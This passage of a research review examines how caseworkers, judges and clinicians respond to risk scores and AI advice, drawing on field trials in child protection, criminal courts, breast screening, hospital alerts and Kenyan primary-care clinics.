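People can also ignore a score because they see no use for it. *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026) analysed transcripts of 41 meetings in Douglas County, Colorado, where teams of caseworkers decided which of 207 reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate. Some teams, chosen at random, could see a score from 1 to 20 for the risk that the authorities would remove the child from home within two years. These teams discussed each report before looking at the score.

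When the score matched their view, caseworkers noted this and moved on, and the researchers never saw them question such a score. They found scores in the middle of the range unhelpful. One called a 12 "a very neutral number", and another called middling scores "useless". Caseworkers had to decide whether to investigate, and a middling score seemed to support neither choice.

But the caseworkers could have learned more from these scores than they did. One team shrugged at an 8, which meant the child had less than a 5 per cent chance of removal. The screen also showed that percentage, but caseworkers discussed only the score out of 20. Teams could have made every score meaningful by agreeing on a level of risk that called for an investigation, but Eiermann and colleagues saw none do this.

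When a score contradicted their decision, caseworkers usually explained it away. They said the software gave too much weight to a family's history or to one factor such as alcohol, or that it lacked context. Some of these objections were fair. The score left out the new report, so an urgent case, such as a child just injured in a family with no record, could score low. Other objections were guesses, because caseworkers knew little about how the software worked. Some assumed it used parents' criminal records, which it did not.

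The researchers found only two decisions that changed after a high score. In one, a score of 16 led a team to take a second look at ambiguous injuries. In the other, a score of 20 made a caseworker uncomfortable about closing a report of sexual abuse, so the team asked colleagues who were already investigating the family to look into it. Both teams became more cautious, which suggests that fear of missing a child in danger played a part. In another meeting, caseworkers worried that a supervisor would reverse their decision "because of the score".

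This evidence comes from one county soon after it introduced the tool, and the caseworkers knew that researchers were recording them. The teams also decided before they saw the score, which may have made them less willing to change their minds, as in experiments that record a first answer. But similar behaviour appears in courts. Albright cites ethnographies by Christin (2017) and Pruss (2023) for a "decoupling" between how institutions expect people to use algorithms and how people use them, and Pruss describes judges who ignored a risk tool. Staff who are required to consult a score they consider useless may open it and carry on as before, so a record that they viewed it is poor evidence that it influenced their decision.

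### Which of these forces can a laboratory reproduce?

| Force | Usual direction | Could a laboratory task reproduce it? |
|---|---|---|
| Blame that the author of the recommendation shares | Following | Partly: researchers can set smaller penalties for errors that match the advice |
| Voters' scrutiny | Following advice to detain | Hardly |
| Fear of a lawsuit | Following alerts | Partly: mock jurors can judge a decision, but participants risk no lawsuit |
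| Sole responsibility for damage | Refusing | Partly: it requires experienced staff and something they could damage |
| Effort of checking | Following | Yes: researchers can vary the time and pay |
| Advice that seems uninformative | Ignoring | Yes, with realistic cases and people who know the job |

The effort of checking is the easiest reason to reproduce in a laboratory, because checking is tedious there too. Dell'Acqua's experiment was close to a laboratory task, with real recruiters making an artificial hiring decision. The amount of slacking may still differ at work, where employees have a reputation to protect and other cases waiting.

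Allen and Choudhury argue that accountability is hard to observe in a laboratory. Their own experiment suggests it is possible with the right people, since it took place in a supervised conference room with requests the organisers had written. Unlike students given an imaginary server, the participants used their normal work laptops and the company's own software, which may be why senior staff still worried about breaking something.

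A laboratory experiment could also test whether blame explains the Kentucky results more directly than Kentucky's records can. Researchers could give all participants the same prediction, add a recommendation for half of them, and vary whether following it reduces the penalty for a mistake. If people followed the recommendation just as often when it gave them no protection, blame would be a poor explanation. The experiment could not show how much the judges in a particular court fear the voters, though, and a tool that protects judges from blame in one county may not protect them in another.

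## Do risk scores change outcomes in courts and child protection?

Researchers have forecast much larger benefits from risk scores in courts than they have measured there. In the best-known forecast, *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Kleinberg and colleagues (2018) trained a machine-learning model on past bail cases and simulated a court that jailed the defendants with the highest predicted risk. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019) cites the main result, that the algorithm could cut crime by up to 24 per cent without increasing the jail population. Alternatively, the court could jail far fewer people with no increase in crime.

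In the simulation, the algorithm replaced the judge. In real courts, judges receive the score but can ignore it, and they may care about things other than the chance of another offence. Kentucky and Virginia adopted scores but left the decisions to judges.

### Two states that gave judges a score

Stevenson (2018), in *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action*, used records of more than a million criminal cases to study the 2011 Kentucky law that Albright later examined, which made risk assessment a mandatory part of bail decisions. Judges changed how they set bail, but the share of defendants released rose only slightly, and over time judges returned to their old habits. Missed court dates and pretrial crime also rose. If the scores had helped judges choose better, Kentucky could probably have released a few more people without those increases. But the study largely compares results over time,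 so other changes in the state may have affected them.

Virginia provides a better comparison because its policy covered only some offenders. In the early 2000s the state added risk scores to its sentencing guidelines for nonviolent felons and sex offenders. If a nonviolent offender scored below a cut-off, the guidelines recommended diversion, meaning a sentence without jail or prison. For sex offenders, a high score raised the upper end of the recommended sentence. Judges could depart from the guidelines in both cases.

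Stevenson and Doleac first compared people just on either side of the cut-offs. Nonviolent offenders just below a cut-off were 6 percentage points less likely to go to jail or prison than those just above it, and their sentences were about 23 per cent shorter. The recommendation therefore influenced judges, although they diverted fewer than half of the people the guidelines recommended for diversion.

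Stevenson and Doleac estimated the policy's overall effect by comparing changes in sentences and reoffending among eligible offenders with changes among offenders the policy did not cover. Among nonviolent offenders, high scorers got longer sentences and low scorers got shorter ones, but total use of jail and prison stayed the same. They found no robust evidence that reoffending fell, although shifting the same total time behind bars toward riskier people should have prevented more crime. Judges also appeared to use the scores less over time.

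For sex offenders, the risk score could only lengthen the recommended sentence, yet their sentences became shorter on average after the state introduced the tool. Stevenson and Doleac suggest that a low score gave judges political cover for leniency, which resembles Albright's explanation of the Kentucky results. Many judges told them that releasing someone who reoffends has worse consequences for a judge than jailing someone needlessly. The study did not test whether political cover caused the shorter sentences.

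### Judges who would not jail the young

Reshuffling the sentences of nonviolent offenders did little, and Stevenson and Doleac's main explanation is age. Young people reoffend more, so almost every risk tool gives them high scores. But judges have long given young people lighter sentences because they consider them less to blame.

The researchers simulated what would have happened if judges had followed every recommendation. Compared with older defendants, young defendants would have become 15 percentage points more likely to go to jail or prison, and their sentences would have grown by 53 per cent. The actual relative increases were 4 points and 12 per cent, about a quarter of the simulated ones.

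A made-up example shows how much this can matter. Suppose a state has 100 offenders and prison places for 20. The 20 with the highest scores each have a 50 per cent chance of reoffending if they stay free, and the other 80 each have a 30 per cent chance. Imprisoning 20 people at random would stop 6.8 from reoffending, on average, and imprisoning the 20 highest scorers would stop 10. Now suppose 12 of those 20 are young, and the judge spares them and imprisons 12 low scorers instead. That would stop 7.6, so the tool would lose three quarters of its advantage over random selection.

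A judge who is reluctant to jail young people has not necessarily made a mistake. Stevenson and Doleac argue that simulations such as Kleinberg and colleagues' may count deliberate leniency as bad prediction and so overstate the possible gains from using an algorithm. They expect judges to show the same reluctance at bail hearings, even where the law allows detention only to prevent misconduct. The simulation of strict adherence shows how sentences would have changed, but not how much crime would have fallen.

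The researchers also examined two other explanations. One was that prison makes high-risk people more likely to offend later, cancelling out the crimes prevented while they are locked up. In the data, however, incarceration reduced reoffending on balance for up to seven years after sentencing. The other was that Virginia's tool was a poor one. A model the researchers built themselves explained less than 3 per cent of the variation in who reoffended, even under ideal conditions. Both tools could still sort many defendants into higher and lower risk, but it is unclear how much this added to what judges already knew.

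### Fewer injured children in Colorado

Child protection agencies have had better results. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) reports a randomised trial in a large Colorado county, where teams of about six social workers meet on weekday mornings to decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. Like Douglas County's tool, the county's tool scores each child from 1 to 20 for the risk of removal from home within two years. That risk is below 0.5 per cent for a score of 1, 14 per cent for a score of 15 and 48 per cent for a score of 20. The score depends mostly on the family's past contact with the agency and, as in Douglas County, leaves out the new allegation.

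The trial ran from November 2020 to March 2022 and included 4,681 children. It randomly assigned each child to a group whose scores the team could see or a group whose scores it could not, and the child stayed in that group if somebody reported the family again. Using the tool was voluntary, but teams wrote down the score in 73 per cent of the cases where they had access to it. Grimon and Mills then linked the children to statewide hospital records, which the teams could not see and the tool's developers had not used.

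In the February 2026 version of the study, children whose teams had access to the score made 21 per cent fewer hospital visits for injuries. An index of visits that could indicate maltreatment was 0.05 standard deviations lower. Both estimates are imprecise. If the tool had no effect, chance alone would produce a difference in injury visits at least this large about 7 per cent of the time. The plausible range is a reduction of about 2 to 40 per cent. The total number of hospital visits hardly changed, so families do not seem to have started avoiding hospitals.

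Teams seem to have achieved this by choosing better among children with similar scores. They did not do it by following the score, since they investigated about 30 per cent of reports with or without the tool, and investigated high-scoring children no more often with it than without it. Of the children whom teams decided not to investigate, those whose teams had the score came to less harm afterwards. Investigators, who did not receive the score, found injuries on about 11 per cent of the children they visited in the group with the tool, compared with 6 per cent in the other group.

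Grimon and Mills suggest that the score saved teams some of the work of piecing together a family's history and let them concentrate on the new allegation. In their discussion notes, teams with the tool were 4 percentage points more likely to mention siblings or custody, and also 4 points more likely to use words about timing, such as "new" or "prior". The benefits were almost entirely in complicated cases, such as those where the notes recorded uncertainty or the discussion lasted at least 15 minutes. These findings fit the explanation, but small changes in the notes cannot prove that a change in attention protected the children.

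### Why 29 per cent became 21

The January 2025 version of the study reported that injury visits fell by 29 per cent, or 0.060 per child, from 0.210. The 2026 version reports a fall of 0.034 per child. The results differ most likely because the two versions count different children. The 2026 version includes all 4,681 children in the trial, while the earlier one includes only the 3,431 who entered in the first year, for whom the researchers had at least eight months of hospital records.

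There is a case for restricting the hospital results to the first year, which gives the higher figure. Children who joined late had little time to show a benefit, and the county made scores available for everybody when the trial ended, which would shrink the difference between the groups. But Grimon and Mills had not planned this restriction in advance, so the lower figure is safer to quote. They also had not planned how to combine the hospital outcomes into an index, though several other ways of combining them give similar results.

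An earlier draft reported a quite different effect on the teams' decisions, with workers who had the tool becoming less likely to investigate high-scoring families. Grimon and Mills traced this result to 544 children whose reports had gone to overflow meetings, and removed those children from the analysis. The correction is reasonable, since the meeting notes confirm that workers there did not consult the scores. But the results changed so much between versions that they need a second trial.

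Much of the benefit also depends on a small number of children. Grimon and Mills estimate that the tool kept about 20 children out of the worst 1 per cent on the harm index, where the typical child had an urgent hospital visit every three months. Preventing even a few such cases would easily justify the tool's cost of about $280,000 over two years, but with so few children involved, the result could be quite different in another county.

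### Would following the score have been better still?

Grimon and Mills also estimated what would have happened if the county had ignored its workers and investigated the 30 per cent of children with the highest scores. The trial had no such group, partly because the law would not allow it. A child with no history but a clear allegation of sexual abuse must get an investigation whatever the score. The researchers therefore used the children whose teams had no score, and sorted them by what the workers did and what the algorithm would have done:

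| | High score: algorithm would investigate | Lower score: algorithm would not |
|---|---|---|
| **Workers investigated** | Outcome known | Assume the child would have been just as safe without an investigation |
| **Workers did not investigate** | Outcome depends on how much an investigation would have helped | Outcome known |

The assumption in the top right favours the algorithm because it counts every investigation the algorithm would have skipped as unnecessary. For the bottom left, the researchers tried a range of values for how much an investigation helps.

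At realistic values, children did slightly better when workers had the score than in this best case for the algorithm, but the difference could easily be due to chance. Grimon and Mills say in the 2025 abstract that the comparison confirms complementarity, but the result is too uncertain to confirm it. Still, the algorithm alone would probably have done worse than its best case, so the comparison gives the county no reason to let the algorithm decide.

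They also considered a softer rule that would require an investigation for very high scores. Without the tool, children with a score of 20 whom teams chose not to investigate later suffered harm almost 0.6 standard deviations above average, so the rule might have protected some of them. With the tool, such children were only 0.1 above average. The workers had apparently already found most of the children the rule would have caught.

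### Three other counties

A second trial found benefits through a different mechanism. *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026) randomised 4,752 child referrals over 14 months in Northampton County, Pennsylvania. Supervisors deciding which cases needed closer scrutiny received a risk score alongside the usual records for some of the referrals. The score led to more foster-care placements and services for the children at highest predicted risk, with little change for the rest. Later reports of maltreatment fell.

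High-scoring children got more intervention in Northampton but not in Colorado. Both trials found that access to a score can help, but they do not support a single explanation of how.

A fall in later reports is also weaker evidence of safety than a fall in injuries. A child in foster care no longer lives with the family that a teacher or neighbour might report, so the extra placements alone could reduce the number of reports. Even without this effect, reports are an imprecise sign of harm. *Summarizing Recent Research on Predictive Risk Models in Child Welfare* (2024), from Allegheny County's human services department, explains that the first version of the county's tool predicted both removals and new reports. Later versions stopped predicting new reports because a high score could reflect something other than serious abuse or neglect.

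The third trial, in Douglas County, tested whether access to the tool changed decisions to investigate (Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2022). Its design was poorly suited to measuring what happened to children later. It randomised teams by day, so a family whose first report had no score might well get one the next time. In Grimon and Mills's county, children in the trial averaged slightly more than two reports each, so this would happen often.

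Suppose every child is discussed at two meetings, and each meeting with a score prevents 2 injuries per 100 children. If children stay in their original groups, the group with the tool has 4 fewer injuries per 100 than the other group. If the trial randomly assigns them again at the second meeting, half of each original group has a score there, and the difference shrinks to 2 per 100. A trial needs about four times as many children to detect an effect half as large. Finding no later benefit in Douglas County would therefore be weak evidence that the tool doesn't work.

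A much larger study, *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State* (Haim and Vaithianathan, 2026), found only small effects. It used about 130,000 observations from another screening system in a large western county. For technical reasons, teams could see the score in morning meetings but not in afternoon ones, so the researchers could compare decisions made with and without it. With the score, teams investigated somewhat fewer low-risk reports and chose a less intrusive kind of assessment more often. Decisions about higher-risk reports did not change, and the effects faded over time, as they had in Kentucky and Virginia. Vaithianathan led the development of the tool in Grimon and Mills's trial, so hostility to such tools is unlikely to explain the small effects.

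### Racial disparities

Most field studies of risk scores have found either no clear change in racial gaps or a smaller gap. Critics often expect the scores to widen these gaps, because past arrests and investigations partly reflect how officials have treated different groups. A simulation by Kleinberg and colleagues suggested instead that an algorithm could reduce crime and racial disparities in jailing at the same time.

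In Kentucky, Stevenson found no effect on racial disparities in detention after allowing for different trends across the state's regions. In Virginia, Stevenson and Doleac found no statewide change in racial disparities in sentencing, though their estimates could not rule out a moderate increase in sentences for black defendants relative to white ones. The gap grew in the courts where the score influenced judges most. Black defendants had higher scores on average, and judges were more willing to be lenient with a high-scoring white defendant than with a black defendant who had the same score. Green and Chen's online participants also responded to scores differently depending on the defendant's race. If judges had followed the scores strictly, the difference in leniency would have disappeared, but black defendants would still have had higher scores on average. The simulations suggest, without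 much certainty, that the gap would still have widened.

The Colorado trial included only 170 Black children, so its results on race are uncertain. Without the tool, teams were 20 percentage points more likely to investigate a Black child than another child. The gap was 13 points smaller with the tool, but the standard error was 11 points. The reduction was larger and statistically significant among children with below-median scores, which suggests that low scores made teams reconsider investigations they would otherwise have opened. However, Grimon and Mills found no significant change in the version of this test they had registered in advance, which used the full 1 to 20 scale.

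The results on harm have also become weaker. The 2025 version reported that access to the tool halved the gaps in harm by race, ethnicity, sex and income. In the 2026 version the estimated reductions are still large, at 55 to 82 per cent, but none is statistically significant. There is somewhat firmer evidence that relying on the algorithm alone would have led to investigations of significantly more Hispanic and low-income children than workers investigated without the tool.

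In Northampton County, Baron and colleagues found no evidence that the score widened racial gaps in decisions or outcomes. From Grimon and Mills's description, it appears that Fitzpatrick and colleagues did not examine this question in their Douglas County evaluation.

Evidence from outside the trials is mostly consistent with this. *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2026) studied Allegheny County's tool. Haim and Vaithianathan summarise an earlier version of the paper as finding smaller gaps between Black and white children in screening, case openings and removals from home. They also describe Eiermann's study of 121 counties, where racial gaps narrowed but interventions in poor families may have increased. A county that checks only for racial disparity could miss such an increase.

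### Why might the two fields differ?

Part of the difference may come from what researchers measured. In Colorado, the clearest benefits appeared in hospital records. The agency's own records showed little change. In the group without the tool, 61 per cent of children were the subject of another report, and the tool lowered this by 1.8 percentage points, with a standard error of 2. There was no detectable change in removals from home either. If Grimon and Mills had used only those records, they would have reported no clear benefit, much like the court studies. The court studies used outcomes such as missed hearings and new offences, which also depend on what officials notice and record. Scores might have affected defendants in ways these outcomes do not measure, such as whether they kept a job, but that is speculation.

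Conflicting goals are the best-supported explanation for the results in Virginia, because Stevenson and Doleac measured how far judges departed from the tool to be lenient with young defendants. Child protection workers have less reason to resist a score on principle, since they and the tool's designers both want to find children in danger. But no study has compared the two fields on this, and conflicting goals cannot explain every disappointing result in court. In the mid-Atlantic city that Angelova and colleagues studied, the law required judges to consider only the risk of misconduct, and most of them still did worse than the algorithm.

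The quality of the tools probably matters less. Researchers often measure it by the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen person who later has the predicted outcome was scored higher than a randomly chosen person who does not. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of risk assessment in criminal justice, cites values from 0.64 to 0.73 for pretrial tools. The child protection tools scored 0.76 in Colorado and 0.72 in Allegheny County. This is at most a modest advantage, and the comparison is rough because predicting a child's removal is a different task from predicting a missed hearing.

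A more promising explanation is that the workers had information they knew the tool lacked. The Colorado tool summarised the family's history, while the workers also had the new allegation. Grimon and Mills believe this clear division helped, and changes in the teams' notes offer some support for this. Yet the workers could already look up nearly everything the tool used, so the score mostly saved them effort. It would save less effort for a judge reading a short criminal record. That might explain why scores helped more in child protection, but nobody has tested it across the two fields. One test within child protection would be to give some teams a written summary of the family's history without a score, and see whether they did as well as teams with the score.

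Grimon and Mills also suggest that group discussion may have helped, because several people can question a score that one person would accept or ignore. When they compared larger teams with smaller ones, they could not detect a difference in the tool's effects on harm. Teams also made the decisions in Haim and Vaithianathan's county, where the effects were small and faded, and in Douglas County, where caseworkers usually explained away scores they disagreed with, so group discussion is not enough by itself. To find out whether it helps at all, an agency would have to randomly assign similar cases to a team or a single worker, with and without the score.

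## Do patients do better when clinicians are given AI advice?

Hospitals record deaths, cancers and return visits, so it is easier to find out what happened to patients than what a jailed defendant would have done if released. The clearest gain so far comes from breast screening, although better advice may explain only part of it.

### More cancers found in Sweden

Two radiologists normally read each screening mammogram in Sweden. In the MASAI trial, researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 women to this standard reading or to reading with AI, which gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* explains that one radiologist read the mammograms that scored 1 to 9 and two read those that scored 10. The software also marked suspicious areas on the images.

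Radiologists using AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 with standard reading. They did 44 per cent less reading, with no significant increase in false alarms, according to *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a 2026 position paper. But finding more cancers isn't always a benefit, because some grow too slowly to ever cause harm. A stricter test is the number of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening and before the next one is due.

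*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it. That is 82 cases against 93, according to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*. The difference could easily be chance, since the plausible range runs from 35 per cent fewer interval cancers with AI to 18 per cent more. The trial's main aim was to show that reading with AI was no more than 20 per cent worse on this measure, and it narrowly succeeded. This result is useful because the method saves nearly half of the reading.

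Sensitivity rose significantly, from 73.8 to 80.5 per cent, while specificity was 98.5 per cent in both groups. The rise in sensitivity needs careful reading because of how researchers calculate it:

sensitivity = cancers found at screening ÷ (cancers found at screening + interval cancers)

The detection rates imply that radiologists found about 340 cancers with AI and 265 without it, a difference of 75, but there were only 11 fewer interval cancers with AI. Most of the extra cancers would therefore probably not have been diagnosed within two years without AI. Some would have appeared later and been harder to treat, and others might never have caused trouble. Most of the extra cancers were small and invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes, which the position paper treats as a sign of real benefit. The next screening round would be a good check, because radiologists should find fewer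 cancers in the AI group if AI mainly finds them earlier.

MASAI's results reflect more than reliance on the AI's advice, because the AI also changed how many radiologists read each image and sorted the images by risk. A 44 per cent cut in readings implies that two radiologists still read about one mammogram in eight. In a later comparison of software versions, the version used in MASAI gave its top score to 87 per cent of the cancers found at screening. A radiologist reading top-scoring mammograms would therefore see cancer about seven times as often as usual, and people miss fewer targets when targets are common. This sorting could have improved detection even if the radiologists had ignored every mark the AI made on the images. Older computer-aided detection software, which had a poor record in US clinics, only marked the images.

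In another study, ScreenTrustCAD, two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the AI's result, and the AI acted as a third reader that could send a case to their joint discussion. This worked better than two radiologists alone, according to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*. To find out how much of MASAI's gain came from advice, researchers would need to compare four groups: sorting only, marks only, both and neither.

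### An alert that made no difference overall

Alerts are a simpler test of advice because they usually leave the staffing unchanged. *Electronic health record alerts for acute kidney injury* (Wilson, Martin and colleagues, 2021) tested one at six hospitals in the north-eastern United States. Acute kidney injury is a sudden loss of kidney function that causes no symptoms at first, so doctors often miss it. The software looked for it in blood tests and randomly assigned half of the 6,030 patients to have a message pop up whenever a doctor or other prescriber opened their record. For the rest, it recorded the alert without showing it.

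Within 14 days, 21.3 per cent of patients in the alert group and 20.9 per cent in the group without alerts had died, needed dialysis or developed a more severe kidney injury. The trial was large enough to rule out the 20 per cent reduction the researchers had hoped for.

A null result like this has three common explanations. The tool may be useless, because it is wrong or tells clinicians what they already know. Clinicians may ignore good advice. Or they may follow it, but the care it leads to may not help. The hospital would need better software in the first case, a better way of presenting the advice in the second and a better treatment in the third. Three kinds of data help to tell them apart:

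| Explanation | Does the advice catch mistakes clinicians would otherwise make? | Does care differ between the groups? | Does the changed care help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Useless tool | Rarely | Perhaps | No |
| Ignored advice | Often | Hardly | Not tested |
| Advice followed without benefit | Often | Yes | No |

Silent alerts help answer the first question, because researchers can compare them with what clinicians did unprompted and with the patient's eventual diagnosis. The second requires treatment records from both groups. The share of alerts that clinicians accepted is not enough, since they might have given some of the recommended treatments anyway. The third often requires a separate trial of the treatment. The trial of the tool also has to be large enough, because a small trial can show "no significant difference" even when the tool works.

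Trials of kidney alerts include examples of doctors ignoring advice and of doctors following it without benefit to patients. *For Whom the Bell Tolls*, a review, describes an earlier trial by Wilson and colleagues with about 2,400 patients in Pennsylvania. Doctors who received the alert consulted kidney specialists no more often and prescribed no fewer drugs that can damage the kidneys, and their patients did no better. The doctors seem to have ignored the alert, although they may already have known about the kidney injury.

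Li, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Automated Electronic Alert for the Care and Outcomes of Adults*, tested an alert combined with recommended steps for 2,208 patients in China. Doctors followed the advice, diagnosing the condition it flagged more often and treating it more, but patients' kidney function and other outcomes did not improve.

The 2021 trial falls between these two. Doctors recorded the injury for 70 per cent of patients with the alert and 63 per cent without it, and ordered a fluid drip for 38 per cent and 35 per cent respectively. They consulted kidney specialists equally often in both groups. The alert identified the kidney injury but did not recommend a treatment for the individual patient, and few treatments for kidney injury have proven benefits.

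More specific advice may work better. The Hospitalist reported in 2022 on a later trial by Wilson's team, which included more than 5,000 patients and tested alerts about drugs that could make kidney injury worse. Doctors stopped more of these drugs, and one subgroup of patients did better. *Electronic Alert Systems for Patients With Acute Kidney Injury* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2024) pooled 13 studies and found that alerts were associated with less worsening of the injury but not with fewer deaths.

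### More deaths at two hospitals

At the two non-teaching hospitals in the 2021 trial, 59 patients (15.6 per cent) in the alert group died within 14 days, compared with 33 (8.6 per cent) in the group without alerts. This worrying difference was not visible in the trial's overall result. At the four teaching hospitals, slightly fewer patients died with the alert, but that difference could be due to chance.

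Wilson and colleagues had planned to compare the hospitals, but they grouped them by teaching status only after seeing the results. Six hospitals can be divided into two groups in 31 ways, so some division may show a large difference by chance. But the death rate for such patients at these two hospitals had also been 8.6 per cent two years before the trial, so the group without alerts was typical and the alert group was unusual. Allowing for how ill the patients were at the start reduced the estimated increase in the risk of death from 82 to 58 per cent.

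The researchers searched the records but could not explain the deaths by extra fluids, drugs, specialist consultations, the type of staff who saw the alert or the number of other alerts. Perhaps the alerts distracted staff from more urgent problems, or led them to act when waiting would have been better. The ethics boards had allowed the trial to run without patients' consent because an on-screen message seemed to carry so little risk. Without a control group, the hospitals would probably not have noticed 26 extra deaths spread over many months.

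### Why fast responders are a poor comparison

Hospitals also use alerts for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection in which early antibiotics can be very important. In *Prospective, multi-site study of patient outcomes after implementation of the TREWS machine learning-based early warning system for sepsis*, Adams, Henry and colleagues (2022) followed 6,877 patients with sepsis at five US hospitals. The software had flagged all of them before they received antibiotics. After adjustment for differences between patients, the death rate was 3.3 percentage points lower among those whose alert a clinician confirmed within three hours than among the rest.

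This comparison cannot show that the alert saved lives, because every patient in it had an alert. It also cannot show that faster responses saved lives, because clinicians do not choose at random which alerts to answer quickly. An invented example shows how large the distortion could be. Suppose response speed has no effect on survival, and 10 per cent of 500 patients with obvious sepsis will die, compared with 20 per cent of 500 patients with confusing symptoms. Clinicians respond quickly to 400 of the obvious cases and 100 of the confusing ones.

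| | Obvious cases | Confusing cases | Deaths | Death rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quick response | 400 | 100 | 40 + 20 = 60 | 12% |
| Slow response | 100 | 400 | 10 + 80 = 90 | 18% |

The death rate is 6 percentage points lower among patients who get a quick response, even though the speed of the response makes no difference to anyone. Adams and colleagues adjusted for how ill patients were, which removes part of this problem. But a hospital's data may not show how confusing a case looked at the bedside, or how many other emergencies the ward had that night. A ward that answers alerts quickly may also give better care in other ways.

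The results are still useful because they are what one would expect if the alert worked and clinicians acted on it. A randomised trial like the one of kidney alerts could test whether the alert worked.

### Eye screening in Thailand

Some tools fail before they give clinicians any advice. In *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics for the Detection of Diabetic Retinopathy* (2020), Beede, Baylor and colleagues observed nurses at 11 Thai clinics using a Google system that checks photographs of diabetic patients' eyes for damage. The nurses had previously sent the photographs to specialists and waited weeks for an answer, which the system was meant to give within minutes.

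The AI system rejected 21 per cent of the first 1,838 images as too poor to assess. It had strict standards for image quality, and many clinics took the photographs in rooms that they could not darken properly. Nurses were frustrated when it rejected a photograph in which they could see a healthy eye, because the patient might then have to travel to a specialist unnecessarily. Some images took more than a minute to upload over slow connections, while patients queued. At one clinic, the internet failed for two hours and the number of people screened that day fell from 200 to 100.

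Some nurses also discouraged patients from taking part, because a patient who got an immediate result might learn right away that they needed to go to a distant hospital. The study had no control group and did not measure anyone's eyesight, so it cannot show whether patients gained or lost overall. But a laboratory test with clear photographs and a fast connection would have missed most of these problems. In the table above, this case would resemble a useless tool, although the software may have been accurate on the images it accepted.

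### A safety net for clinics in Nairobi

The largest tests of language-model advice in real patient care come from Penda Health, a chain of low-cost clinics in Kenya. Most of its patients see clinical officers, who have three years of academic training and a one-year internship. In 2024 Penda gave them a tool called AI Consult, which commented on a patient's notes when the officer clicked a button. Officers used it in about 60 per cent of visits.

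*Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* reviews 1,469 of these visits. In 62 per cent, the officer changed nothing in the notes after seeing the advice. The advice was actively harmful in 115 visits, and in 67 of these the harmful recommendation appeared in the final notes. In 118 visits, the final notes fully removed a risk to the patient that was present in the officer's first notes. Penda's own audit of 100 visits had found no unsafe advice. At the larger review's rate of 7.8 per cent, an audit of that size would almost certainly have found some, so the two sets of reviewers probably applied different standards.

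Penda then rebuilt the tool to check the notes automatically at each stage of a visit. A green tick meant no concerns and a yellow bell offered optional advice. A red warning popped up for serious problems, and the officer had to acknowledge it before continuing. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) reports on nearly 40,000 visits from January to April 2025, when Penda gave this version to a random half of its officers and ran it in silent mode for the rest.

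At first the warnings had little effect. About 35 to 40 per cent of visits ended with a red warning unresolved, whether or not the officer could see it. Penda's managers reviewed the warnings and thought most were good, and from March they promoted the tool. Respected colleagues at each clinic explained the tool and coached officers, and each officer received their rate of unresolved warnings and their rank among their peers. The rate fell to 20 per cent among officers with the tool and stayed at about 40 per cent among the others.

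Independent doctors who read the notes also saw a larger benefit after the change:

| Reduction in visits with an error | First month | After active promotion began |
|---|---|---|
| Taking the history | 16.7% | 31.8% |
| Ordering tests | 13.8% | 10.3% |
| Diagnosis | 6.4% | 16.0% |
| Treatment | 4.3% | 12.7% |

In the later period, treatment errors fell from about 57 to 49 per cent of visits. Korom and colleagues credit active promotion for much of the improvement. It probably helped, but Penda did not test it separately. During the first month, its engineers also fixed a fault that made the advice arrive too late and adjusted which problems triggered a warning, and officers had more time to learn the tool.

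One death shows how much it can matter how a tool is introduced. Early in the first month, an officer with the tool saw an infant with vomiting, fever and low blood oxygen. The software issued several red warnings recommending oxygen, but red warnings did not yet appear reliably, and nobody knows whether the officer saw them. The infant died. In the other group, where the software ran without showing officers its advice, a young adult with chest pain died after it had recommended a closer examination of the heart and lungs.

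Better notes did not clearly improve how patients felt. About a week after the visit, 3.8 per cent of patients in the AI group and 4.3 per cent in the other group said they were not feeling better. That difference could be due to chance, and only about 40 per cent of patients answered. Some of the patient measures were also poor guides to the quality of care. Patients were less likely to seek care elsewhere if they had received inappropriate medicines (7.9 per cent) than if they had not (12.3 per cent), presumably because they had wanted the medicines.

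The notes are also an uncertain measure. The tool prompted officers to write more, so the doctors judging the visits had fuller notes to read in the AI group. Those doctors often disagreed about whether a visit contained an error. OpenAI, whose model the tool used, paid for the study and took part in the analysis.

### The randomised trial that followed

A more independent trial began at Penda four days after the first study ended. It randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without the tool and followed more than 9,000 of their patients for 14 days (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*). The main outcome was treatment failure, which included returning with the same symptoms, needing emergency care, and harm from a missed diagnosis or wrong prescription.

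Treatment failed for 2.2 per cent of patients in the AI group and 2.0 per cent in the other group. After adjusting for differences between clinics and officers, the researchers estimated that the tool lowered the odds of failure by 23 per cent, with a plausible range from 45 per cent lower to 8 per cent higher. Adjustment was reasonable because the groups were spread unevenly across the clinics, with one clinic supplying 23 per cent of the AI group's patients and 9 per cent of the other group's. But this is weak evidence of a benefit, because treatment failed slightly more often in the AI group before adjustment.

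A panel of Kenyan family doctors reviewed 1,000 of the trial's red warnings and judged 92 per cent of them safe and appropriate, or mostly so. Officers followed the advice fully in only 20 per cent of these cases, partly in 57 per cent and not at all in 23 per cent. The panel considered the officers' response justified in just 28 per cent. The tool was therefore probably not useless, despite the trial's null result, and officers failed to use much of its advice. Penda added no incentives to use the tool during this trial.

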